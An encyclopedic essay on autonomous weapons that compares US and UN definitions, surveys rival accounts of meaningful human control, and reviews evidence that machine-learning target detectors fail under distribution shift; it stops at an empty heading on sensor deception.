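# Meaningful Human Control of Machine Learning Systems and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons

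## Autonomous weapons, machine learning and the laws of war

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Such weapons have existed for decades, many of them built to shoot down incoming missiles. The newer development is software that recognises vehicles and people in camera images and can run on a small drone. Since about 2012, governments, soldiers, lawyers and philosophers have argued over whether, and under what conditions, armies may use autonomous weapons. Much of the argument concerns meaningful human control, which roughly means enough control for people to direct a system's use of force and to answer for it. A similar question arises for any system that can do serious harm and is built with machine learning, meaning that engineers fit its behaviour to data or feedback instead of writing it out rule by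 rule. Weapons are a special case because they are designed to do harm.

### One attack, from search to strike

A military unit might use a small armed drone to hunt enemy artillery. A commander decides that the guns shelling a certain town are worth attacking and sends the drone to look for them. The drone flies a search pattern over fields and treelines while its camera streams images. Detection occurs when a shape stands out from the background. Identification establishes that the shape is a howitzer, not a tractor, and that it belongs to the enemy. Tracking keeps the camera on it while the drone circles. Selection is the choice of this howitzer, out of everything in view, as the target. Engagement is the strike. Afterwards, somebody looks at the wreckage and decides whether to strike again.

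People can do all of this, and often still do. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), puts the crew for a typical Ukrainian or Russian strike at three to six people for one drone hitting one target. The crew includes a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to attack. But software can take over almost any of these jobs in the air. An autopilot flies the search pattern, a recognition program flags the howitzer, a tracker holds it in the frame, and a guidance program steers the last stretch even if jamming has cut the radio link.

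Under US policy, a weapon can automate nearly the whole targeting sequence without counting as autonomous. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) classes a weapon as "semi-autonomous" even if it finds, tracks and identifies possible targets, points them out to an operator, ranks the ones the operator has selected, times the shot and homes in, as long as a person decides which targets to attack. A weapon that also selects its targets is autonomous, even if a human pilot flew it all the way to the target area. Diplomats call identifying, selecting and engaging a target the critical functions, and most disputes about definitions concern these three verbs.

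A machine selects a target when a measurement crosses some threshold and the program moves on to its next instruction. The machine does not deliberate, though the word "select" can suggest that it does. Gubrud (2015), a physicist and a critic of the US policy, nonetheless found the policy's definition helpful because it avoids arguments about free will and moral autonomy and depends only on whether a person has to intervene again before the weapon attacks.

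### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand classifies weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a drone that finds a howitzer waits until someone approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the drone attacks unless someone stops it. With the human out of the loop, the drone attacks and nobody is in a position to approve or veto it. Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts' *The debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems has reached a fever pitch* (2021) equates "fully autonomous" with the out-of-the-loop position, which is how many people use the phrase. The US directive also counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, calling it an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", since it can attack while its operator does nothing.

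The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe how a weapon is used, not its hardware. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit more than one of the official US definitions, depending on the mode they run in. Its example is C-RAM, which defends bases by shooting down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Whether a given C-RAM is autonomous depends on the setting its crew has chosen. The Pentagon treats a weapon with both autonomous and non-autonomous modes as autonomous when deciding whether senior officials must review it. The three terms also don't indicate how much the operator knows or how long they have to decide. An operator is in the loop whether they have two seconds and a blurred image or an hour and three independent sources.

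### Two definitions compared

The US Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that there is no agreed international definition of autonomous weapons. Two wordings dominate the discussion. US policy defines an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The UN wording comes from the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty restricts particular kinds of weapon, and its 128 parties decide by consensus. The group's *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft that its chair revised from session to session, describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and other technology able to "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes in those tasks.

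The extra verb matters to governments because it affects which weapons a future agreement would cover. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) describe two camps in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. India, Japan and Singapore want all three functions in the text. They see identification as a precondition for selection and worry that leaving it out would extend the talks to weapons such as guided missiles. Most other states, including New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, reply that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that a separate verb may narrow the scope too far.

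The two wordings are closer than they appear, because the American glossary defines "target selection" as the identification of a target, or of a specific group of targets, for engagement. The US definition therefore already includes "identify", the verb that the UN text adds. The wordings differ mainly for crude weapons. A device that strikes any warm object passing in front of it selects targets in a sense, but it hardly identifies them. If "identify" is a separate test, it would be easiest to argue that the least discriminating weapons fall outside the UN text, which would be an odd result for an agreement meant to protect civilians.

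The US directive and the UN draft also agree that describing a kind of target is different from selecting one. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to attack any tank of a certain model inside a certain valley. Under the US directive, the operator has not selected the targets, because a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific target group but a model of tank does not. Under the UN draft, a weapon likewise still qualifies as autonomous when a human sets the parameters of the target.

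Definitions of autonomous weapons also differ over the word "lethal". The US directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force. In the UN talks, Bruun and colleagues report, China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word, which appears in the group's title and mandate. Most states wanted to remove it, arguing that lethality results from how a weapon is used and is not a property of the weapon, and that the word might create a loophole for systems that injure people or destroy objects. The December 2025 draft keeps "lethal" but adds a clause under which a weapon is not excluded merely because it can be used without killing.

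### Five weapons on the map

The table applies both wordings to five familiar cases.

| Weapon | What or who selects the target | US directive | UN draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure-triggered landmine | The mine, when something presses on it | Outside, because the directive excludes mines | Doubtful, because the mine identifies nothing |
| Ship's automatic missile defence | The system, from its radar data | Autonomous, with an operator supervising | Inside |
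| Loitering munition hunting any radar in an area | The munition | Autonomous | Inside |
| Drone that a pilot steers into its target | The pilot | Outside if manual throughout, semi-autonomous if software homes in on the pilot's choice | Outside |
| Target-recommendation program | The person who accepts the recommendation | At most part of a semi-autonomous system | Outside |

The landmine is the oldest machine discussed here and the hardest to classify. No person chooses the individual victim, which is what worries people about autonomous weapons. Yet the US directive excludes mines, and the UN draft leaves open the possibility of excluding certain types of system. Mines are still regulated under their own treaties.

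Most governments find autonomous weapons easiest to accept in ship defence. A crew may have well under a minute to respond once an anti-ship missile comes over the horizon, so a gun that needs approval for each shot may fire too late. The Pentagon therefore exempts such systems from its senior review if an operator supervises them, they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people, and they defend against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise.

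A loitering munition is a cross between a missile and a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target to dive on. Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, can stay up for up to two and a half hours, according to the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts. Crews commonly launch it with specific objectives programmed in, but the longer it circles, the less they can know about what it will meet. Other loitering munitions are semi-autonomous, sending video back to an operator who picks the target. Under the American scheme, "fire and forget" missiles also count as semi-autonomous, although no one guides them after launch. Human control over which target they hit depends on the crew following procedure, since the crew is supposed to fire so that the chosen target is the only one in the seeker's view when it switches on.

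The recommendation program, a kind of decision-support system, does not fire weapons, and neither definition covers it. CSIS thinks this is a mistake now that software on a server may direct hundreds of drones, and wants the US definition to cover the software that commands a weapon as well as the weapon. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 had ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. CSIS's proposal is sound for software that sends drones to attack without human approval, although the UN phrase about a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and components seems to cover that case already. The proposal is less useful for a program that only advises. CSIS wants to cover any software whose actions can lead to a kill, but its proposed definition still requires the software to select and engage targets without human intervention, and a program that gives an officer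 a list does not do that.

### Autonomy without learning, learning without autonomy

Autonomy and artificial intelligence are separate properties, though people often treat them as one subject. A landmine runs on a spring or a fuse, and a ship's defensive gun can run on rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as firing at any object that approaches above a certain speed on a course that will hit the ship. Neither uses machine learning. A recommendation program may be built entirely with machine learning but control no weapon. The US directive reflects the difference by applying further tests to "systems incorporating AI capabilities", beyond those that every autonomous weapon must pass. Official language has not always been this careful. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which predates the directive's 2023 version, criticized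 the Pentagon for having begun to use the term "AI-enabled autonomous systems" without defining it anywhere.

The learning component that matters most for weapons is the image classifier. Suppose engineers want software that can tell howitzers from tractors. They collect thousands of photographs, which people label. The classifier is a long chain of arithmetic containing millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in an image's pixels and produces a score for each label, with the scores adding up to 1. The weights start out random, so the first scores are worthless. For each photograph the computer calculates a penalty, commonly −log *p*, where *p* is the score that the correct label received. The penalty is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The computer then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty. After a great many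 adjustments the correct labels get high scores, without anyone having written down what a howitzer looks like. The engineers check the result on photographs they had held back. In use the weights normally stay fixed. For a new camera frame, the output might be howitzer 0.91, tractor 0.07, neither 0.02. Someone must also choose a threshold, say 0.9, above which the software reports a howitzer or, in an autonomous weapon, attacks one. A weapon with a lower threshold misses fewer howitzers but hits more tractors.

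### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles, and the UN draft records the further point that its duties fall on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". Three of its rules come up constantly:

- Distinction: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, so the crew may strike the howitzer but not the farmer on the tractor.
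- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive compared with the direct military advantage, so the crew may not bring down a full apartment block to kill one sniper on its roof.
- Precautions in attack: attackers must do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, so a crew that can wait for a school bus to clear a bridge before destroying it has to wait.

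A classifier's score helps only with the first of these rules, and only in part, because an image can show a howitzer without showing that its crew is trying to surrender. The score does not account for the family in the house behind the gun, or for whether destroying the gun is worth the danger to them. Unless somebody makes that judgement before launch or programs a substitute for it, the attack goes ahead without one.

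### How the debate began

The public debate over autonomous weapons took shape within a few months. In November 2012, Human Rights Watch and a clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. The Pentagon issued the first version of its directive the same month, and according to Human Rights Watch (2023), this made the United States the first country to publish such a detailed policy. A coalition of non-governmental groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013, and that spring Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, urged states to declare moratoria. The CCW's parties took up the subject later that year. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016, a decision in 2016 to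 set up the GGE, and sessions of that group every year from 2017. The chair told a later United Nations meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November, however, opposition from the United States and Russia kept the CCW's parties from agreeing to negotiate a treaty, as reported in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

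## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy. In March 2013 a defence minister told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) compared that promise with a doctrine note that the Ministry of Defence had issued two years earlier. The note said that letting an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the software could weigh the rules of war properly. The promise and the note are compatible only if "control" means very little. Someone always sets some parameters of a weapon's mission, so every autonomous weapon is under human control in that minimal sense. Article 36 wanted the word "meaningful" to describe a stronger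 form of control.

Several rival accounts now say what the something more is. Four cases help to tell them apart:

- A fighter pilot has a few seconds to decide whether to fire a missile at an aircraft too far away to see.
- A ship's missile defence runs on automatic and shoots at incoming missiles, while an operator watches and can switch it off.
- A munition circles over a town for hours, looking for enemy radars, and dives on one without asking anybody.
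- An officer works through a long list of targets from a recommendation program, with little time for each.

### Control over each attack

Article 36 set three requirements for meaningful human control. The people who plan and launch an attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims and the weapon's likely effects, and need to know why a particular object has been suggested as a target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

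These requirements apply to individual attacks, which is the most demanding part of the proposal. One attack may hit several objects, such as a row of parked trucks. But Article 36 argues that control stops being meaningful once a weapon makes a series of attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and its surroundings. Human Rights Watch (2016) likewise wanted control over individual attacks, "not simply overall operations". Article 36 was less definite about missile defences. Supporters of these systems point out that the crew understands the sensor and limits where and how long it runs. Article 36 complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set such limits.

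Heather Roff, a political theorist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 developed the proposal in a 2016 briefing paper for diplomats, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all, and that a person who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. They then list what strengthens control over any technology: the technology is predictable, reliable and transparent; the user has accurate information about the goal, the technology and the setting; a person acts in time, and timely intervention is possible; and people are accountable to a certain standard.

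Roff and Moyes's timing requirement means that a person must launch the weapon while the information behind the decision is still relevant, which rules out very long delays. Later intervention may come from "another system, process, or human", and for some machines "timely" could mean picoseconds. The requirement therefore doesn't oblige a person to be constantly ready to switch the weapon off.

Roff and Moyes also explain why humans should exercise control over each individual attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions places the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Roff and Moyes infer that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack at the tactical level, the level of particular engagements, and that a general's order for a whole campaign is too remote to count. But the law does not limit how far an attack may extend in space or time.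 If an army can call a six-hour hunt across a province one attack, a single launch decision technically satisfies the rule, even though the commander knows almost nothing about what the weapon will meet. Roff and Moyes want the requirement of control to rule out such a broad definition of an attack, though they admit that an attack's limits are open to dispute.

### Starting from weapons already in use

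In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, both then at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took the opposite approach, starting with weapons that armies already use without much controversy and examining what the human contributes. They were responding in part to a stricter standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, which wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate and a way to call off the attack. Horowitz and Scharre reply that people have fired weapons without full awareness since at least the catapult, and that nobody can call back a rock once it is thrown. Nearly every weapon in history fails the stricter standard, so it cannot be used to identify what is new about autonomy.

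They are right about awareness. The rock example is weaker evidence, because the thrower has already chosen the target. When a weapon selects its target after launch, the choice stays open while it flies, so being able to call it off matters much more.

Their own test grows out of a contrast. Someone sits in a room and presses a button whenever a bulb lights up, and each press fires a weapon. A human has fired it, but without meaningful control. A pilot shooting at a distant aircraft also depends on machines for everything they know about the target. But the pilot combines the sensor data with knowledge of the missile, the possible targets and the wider situation, and judges whether this shot is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre extract three conditions from such cases:

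1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They have enough information to ensure that what they do is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
3. Engineers have designed and tested the weapon, and the military has trained its operators, so that people can control it effectively.

Meaningful human control does not require any one person to have all the relevant information. A pilot may rely on a colleague who chose the target, as long as the colleague is accountable for that choice. Automatic missile defences, which at least 30 countries had by 2015, are also under meaningful human control, because their crews set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on and can turn it off.

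Because Horowitz and Scharre derived their conditions from accepted practice, the conditions are unlikely to reveal whether the crew of an existing weapon has too little control. They also leave open what legal role meaningful human control should have. It might help soldiers obey existing law, or it might be a new requirement, in which case a weapon that complied with every existing rule could still be illegal. CNAS (2015) told diplomats that the conditions describe how people control weapons that are not autonomous, and took no position on whether the concept was useful or necessary.

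### Tracking and tracing

Lists of this kind do not explain why information and training should give a person control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) look for an explanation in John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, who think people can be responsible for their actions even if every action has prior causes. On their theory, responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts.

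First, the process that produces the action must respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it must register a strong reason to do otherwise and lead to a different action. An agoraphobic who sees that someone in the street needs help but cannot go out lacks this capacity. Second, the process must be the agent's own, in that the agent has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles an important question by tossing a coin, for example, remains responsible for the result.

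Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this to machines by counting more things as part of the process that produces an action. When an officer acts through a drone, that process includes the drone's sensors and software as well as the officer's staff. Both of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions can then apply to the people and machines together.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes *tracking*. Here they borrow from Robert Nozick, who held that a belief counts as knowledge only if it would change with the facts. Let *P* be "children are present at the target", and let *M* be the sensors and software that an officer uses to find out. *M* tracks *P* if two conditionals hold:

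- If *P* were true, *M* would report *P*.
- If *P* were false, *M* would not report *P*.

The conditionals also cover situations that could have arisen but didn't, so a system that gives correct answers today may still fail them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a classifier that separates wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It could classify every test photograph correctly and still mistake a husky standing in snow for a wolf. Probabilistic software can still satisfy the conditionals, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be. A weapon also has to track in a further sense, by changing its behaviour with the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it. If children arrive and that is a reason to hold fire, the weapon should not strike.

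Ownership becomes *tracing*. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of a crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink. Similarly, at least one person who designs or uses a weapon must understand what it can do and what its use may cause, and at the same time understand that others may rightly blame them for the results.

A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. Imagine a drone that breaks off its attack when civilians come near, reliably enough to pass the tracking test. Its engineers know the rare conditions in which it fails to do so, but assume that officers will deal with those. The officers accept responsibility for its strikes, but think it works everywhere. The drone fails on tracing because nobody has both the knowledge and the responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this split between programmers and commanders,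 and regard it as a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm. A weapon can also pass on tracing and fail on tracking, as when an officer wants to spare farmers but launches a drone that she knows cannot tell tractors from howitzers, aware that she will have to answer for any farmer it kills.

Suppose that the officer in the second example does not care about farmers. The same drone would then count as being under better control, which is an odd result for a test of weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They conclude that both conditions hold, since the weapon responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. They accept that the commander is in control and therefore culpable, but add that control does not make an attack right. The test of weapons can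 avoid the odd result by specifying whose reasons count. If the relevant reasons are those in the law of war, the drone fails whether or not the officer cares about farmers. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use these legal reasons when they judge that the robots of their day would not be under control in unstructured surroundings. They acknowledge that the choice of reasons is a moral question, which the tracking condition cannot settle by itself.

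### Control that varies with the weapon

The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini doubt that one formula for human control can suit every weapon. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they begin with what the human is there to do, and derive three roles from three common objections to autonomous weapons.

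The human is a "fail-safe actor" who can catch a machine's mistakes, because machines and people err differently. In tests, image classifiers have taken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Even if a weapon did better than soldiers on average, it could make disastrous mistakes that a person would have caught. The human is also an "accountability attractor". Criminal law punishes individuals for what they knew or intended, so someone must be close enough to the decision to have that knowledge or intent. Finally, the human is a "moral agency enactor", because respect for human dignity requires a moral agent to make decisions about life and death. This last role depends on the argument from dignity, the most disputed of the three objections. Someone who rejects that argument could still defend human control on the basis of the other two roles, though the case would be weaker where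 only combatants are at risk.

To say how much control the roles require, Amoroso and Tamburrini adapt a scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests alternative targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort.
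5. A program selects and attacks targets with no further human involvement.

"If-then" rules would link these levels to the weapon's purpose and targets, where it operates, and how it works. Loitering, learning and swarming make a weapon harder to predict, so they favour stricter control. The default is level 1 or 2, but states could agree on exceptions. Level 3 might be enough where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas, or where people chose the target during planning and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has changed. Level 4 might be enough for defences that shoot only at objects. In *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), an earlier version of the scheme, Amoroso and Tamburrini were willing to accept level 4 for purely defensive weapons in general.

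Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that level 5 is enough only when the limits on space and time are so tight that a person has in effect chosen the target. When someone fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks, the missiles may determine which tank each will hit, but a human has still chosen the targets. The British Brimstone missile is a closer case. In one mode, it searches for targets inside a box that a person has drawn on the map, which Amoroso and Tamburrini judge to fall just short of meaningful human control. They note that the Royal Air Force considered an earlier, purely autonomous Brimstone incompatible with its rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and asked for a version that let a person pick the target with a laser.

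Their default puts the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, which is sensible for weapons whose behaviour is hard to foresee. But if exceptions need everybody's consent, a single state could block an exception for a harmless weapon as easily as for a dangerous one.

### Verdicts on the four cases

Horowitz and Scharre give explicit verdicts on the pilot and the missile defence, and Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss missile defences and loitering munitions. Most of the other entries below are inferences from the stated conditions.

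| Account | Pilot with seconds to fire | Missile defence on automatic | Munition over a town for hours | Officer with a long list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Control, if the information is adequate | Unsettled; depends on limits of time and place | No control; information goes out of date | No control unless the officer knows why each target is listed |
| Roff and Moyes | Control | Control over a short engagement; doubtful if left running for days | No control; outcomes too hard to predict | No control if the officer merely follows the computer's cue |
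| Horowitz and Scharre | Control | Control | Probably none; hard to ensure a lawful strike | Depends on what the officer knows about each target |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Control, if the pilot understands the missile | Control, if the crew understands the system and the airspace suits it | Tracking probably fails | Tracing fails if the officer overrates the program and nobody else fills the gap |
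| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Control (level 1) | Control under an agreed exception (level 4) | No control (level 5) | Too little control (level 3, no exception) |

The verdicts depend more on how much some person knew about the particular targets when the last human decision was made than on whether a human was in, on or out of the loop. The missile crew mostly passes although it is only on the loop, and the officer with the list may well fail despite being in it. Little besides a missile flies at a warship at that speed and height, so a crew that switches on the defence knows fairly well what it will shoot. The crew that launches a munition over a town knows less with every hour. As Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, an enemy can drive a mobile radar up to a school or a hospital after the launch.

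The accounts could still lead to different judgments about the munition. Suppose intelligence showed a single fixed radar, far from any houses, and the flight would be short. Horowitz and Scharre could then conclude that there was enough information for a lawful attack, since they do not require a way to call it off. Amoroso and Tamburrini could agree only if the launch order was so narrow that it amounted to choosing that radar.

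Amoroso and Tamburrini's exception for planned targets does not cover the officer's case, because a program drew up the list rather than a planner. Under the other accounts, an officer who really assesses each entry has control, and experiments on supervisors provide some evidence of how often people do this.

### Crews who never see the target

The accounts assume that people control ordinary weapons today. Merel Ekelhof, a researcher on military targeting, thinks this assumption needs checking. *Autonomous weapons* (Ekelhof, 2018), a post on an International Committee of the Red Cross blog, describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a recommended mix of weapons and the aim points. The pilot flies within range of the target, the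 aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, the pilot presses the switch, and satellite signals guide the bombs down. The pilot probably never sees the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or analyse whether the attack is lawful.

This is uncomfortably close to pressing a button when a bulb lights up. Ekelhof, who drew on conversations with more than 50 practitioners, concludes that diplomats have been asking about the wrong person. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders made the important decisions before the flight, so control is "distributed" across the targeting process. The useful question is how the whole organisation secures it.

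The objection defeats any account limited to the operator, but few of the main ones are. Article 36 asked for adequate information for the operator "and others responsible for attack planning". Horowitz and Scharre let one person rely on another's decision, and under tracing, the person with the necessary understanding need not be the pilot. The F-16 case also differs from the loitering munition because somebody chose that compound and estimated the harm to people around it. An organisation can divide a judgement among many people, but that does not help if nobody has judged the particular target.

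Lena Trabucco, an international lawyer writing for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, goes further and criticises Article 36's list item by item. She objects that the law already requires attackers to gather information, that requiring a positive human action gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive, and that accountability comes after the attack, too late to affect how the system behaves. She would look for control at every stage of a weapon's life, from software design to the operator's screen. The screen's wording matters because an officer may react differently to a 95 percent chance that a target is hostile than to a 5 percent chance that it isn't.

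Her point about accountability is the weakest. People who expect to be held accountable for a weapon have a reason to test it properly and to refuse to launch it in the wrong place. The overlap with existing law is real, but Roff and Moyes can reply that legal duties attached to an "attack" constrain armies much less if armies can stretch what counts as one attack. She is right that human approval takes time. The delay may be intolerable for a ship under missile attack, which is a good reason to vary the required control, as Amoroso and Tamburrini do, but a weak reason to drop human approval for a munition with hours to spare.

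### Whether the term is too vague to apply

In 2014 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks" from Article 36's phrase. The shortened phrase could refer to control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. Horowitz and Scharre feared that it would become "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". More than ten years later, Liu and Xu (2025) still reported no universally accepted definition in *Human-controllable AI*, and considered the term too unclear to use directly in policy or legislation. The recent UN drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is no more exact.

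Roff and Moyes answer that "meaningful" was always a placeholder for a threshold that states would have to negotiate. The law of war relies on other inexact standards too. Armies apply the proportionality rule, for example, even though nobody can state the point at which expected civilian harm becomes excessive. In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes more specific tests, judging weapons by time, geography and discernment. The first two largely distinguish the missile defence from the munition over the town.

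These replies address how much control is enough, but not UNIDIR's question about what the control is over. The proportionality rule at least names the two things a commander must compare. Under a rule that requires only meaningful human control, an army could argue that it controls a weapon system because it tested the munition, launched it deliberately and can switch it off, even if no one considered the attack that killed a family. A treaty could leave the threshold to be worked out in practice, but it would need to specify whether humans must control each attack.

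### Command instead of control

In *Meaningful Human Command*, the Australian researchers Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the concept of meaningful human control because they think control conflicts with the purpose of autonomy. They define meaningful human control as a relationship in which an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. This requires time and a working radio link, and an enemy will try to deny both. They propose using mission command instead, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. A commander states the purpose of a mission, the desired result and the acceptable risks, and subordinates work out how to achieve that result. Devitt had introduced the phrase "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a somewhat different scheme, in which commanders specify in advance what a weapon may do in various situations, much as patients specify their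 treatment in advance care directives.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and asks it to report any detour that adds more than 5 percent to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 percent. The vehicle's message does not get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander learns of the detour partway along and approves it.

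The ambulance example does not transfer well to weapons. The vehicle exceeded its limit when it lost contact, which was harmless because the commander could approve the detour after it had begun. Approving a strike on the wrong building afterwards would not undo the harm. The definition of control is also narrower than most of those above. Horowitz and Scharre accept weapons that nobody can recall, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept systems that no one directly supervises, provided that they respond to the right human reasons. A machine that follows its commander's intent in effect responds to the commander's reasons.

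The command standard leads to the same answers as most of the other accounts in the cases of the pilot and the missile defence. It offers little help with the officer's list, where the difficulty is whether a person has really assessed the targets. It is more permissive in the case of the town. A well-tested munition with a clear mission and firm limits could apparently hunt for hours under meaningful human command, even if no one looked at any particular radar before the munition dived. Hepworth and colleagues answer worries about accountability by pointing to the chain of command, which always contains someone who decided to deploy the machine. But they accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not extend to machines. When a bus stops beside the radar in the fifth hour, a human subordinate is supposed to notice and decide whether the attack is still justified, and may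 face a court martial for deciding badly.

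## Why learning systems are hard to predict and how designers limit them

Most accounts of meaningful human control require someone to foresee, at least roughly, what a weapon will attack. Engineers who write a weapon's rules by hand can work out from those rules which objects will trigger it. A learned classifier has no such rules, and high accuracy on its training photographs does not show how it will classify other kinds of images. A commander can know the test results, the search area and the flight time and still be unable to predict what the weapon will hit.

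### Conditions that differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a mismatch between a system's training data and the conditions in which it is used. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) produced such a mismatch in a drone simulator. They trained an object detector on 1,000 aerial images of a simulated city in clear weather. On new images of the same kind, 75 percent of its detections were correct, and it found 62 percent of the pedestrians, vehicles and other labelled objects. In the hardest test, which mixed several kinds of bad weather, 16 percent of its detections were correct and it found 14 percent of the objects. The comparison is harsh because the training images contained no bad weather. Detectors trained on rain, snow, fog, dust or falling leaves got 40 to 46 percent of their detections right in the same test.

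An army can collect images of rain before a war, but it can't collect images of everything that might matter. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), by a team that includes US Army researchers, lists differences in urban layouts, road networks, vehicle types, and camera resolution and angle among those that make aerial vehicle detectors less accurate.

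Even a mild shift in the data can multiply errors. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained networks to sort aerial photographs by type of scene, then tested them on a separate collection with the same categories. One network's accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 percent, a nearly ninefold rise in its error rate. A larger network's accuracy fell from 98.8 to 91.5 percent. Better onboard computers will probably ease the problem by letting drones run larger networks, though the larger network's error rate still rose about sevenfold.

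The results on real military footage are worse. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight families of publicly available detectors on new footage from France and Norway of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks. They used average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects without raising false alarms. The best detector scored 29.3. On small objects filmed from the air, none scored above 10 on a stricter version of the measure. However, the detectors had trained on civilian images, and the score penalises a detector that finds a tank but leaves its barrel outside the box it draws. The results are therefore weak evidence about weapons with good military training data, though they are better evidence about cheap drones running software from the internet.

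False alarms endanger civilians more than misses do. A weapon that misses a howitzer wastes a flight, but one that detects a howitzer where there is none may attack whatever is there. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that the share of false detections on one set of thermal images rose from 3 to 76 percent when the detectors had been trained on other datasets.

Software that detected the shift could hold fire, but Almansour and Tonguz found the shift difficult to detect from single images. Warning methods that were set to correctly judge 95 percent of one kind of image misjudged 83 to 88 percent of the other. Methods that compared batches of 16 to 64 images generally did better. A batch can reveal that the landscape has changed, but a weapon about to attack a vehicle needs a judgement about that particular target.

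### Deceiving the sensor

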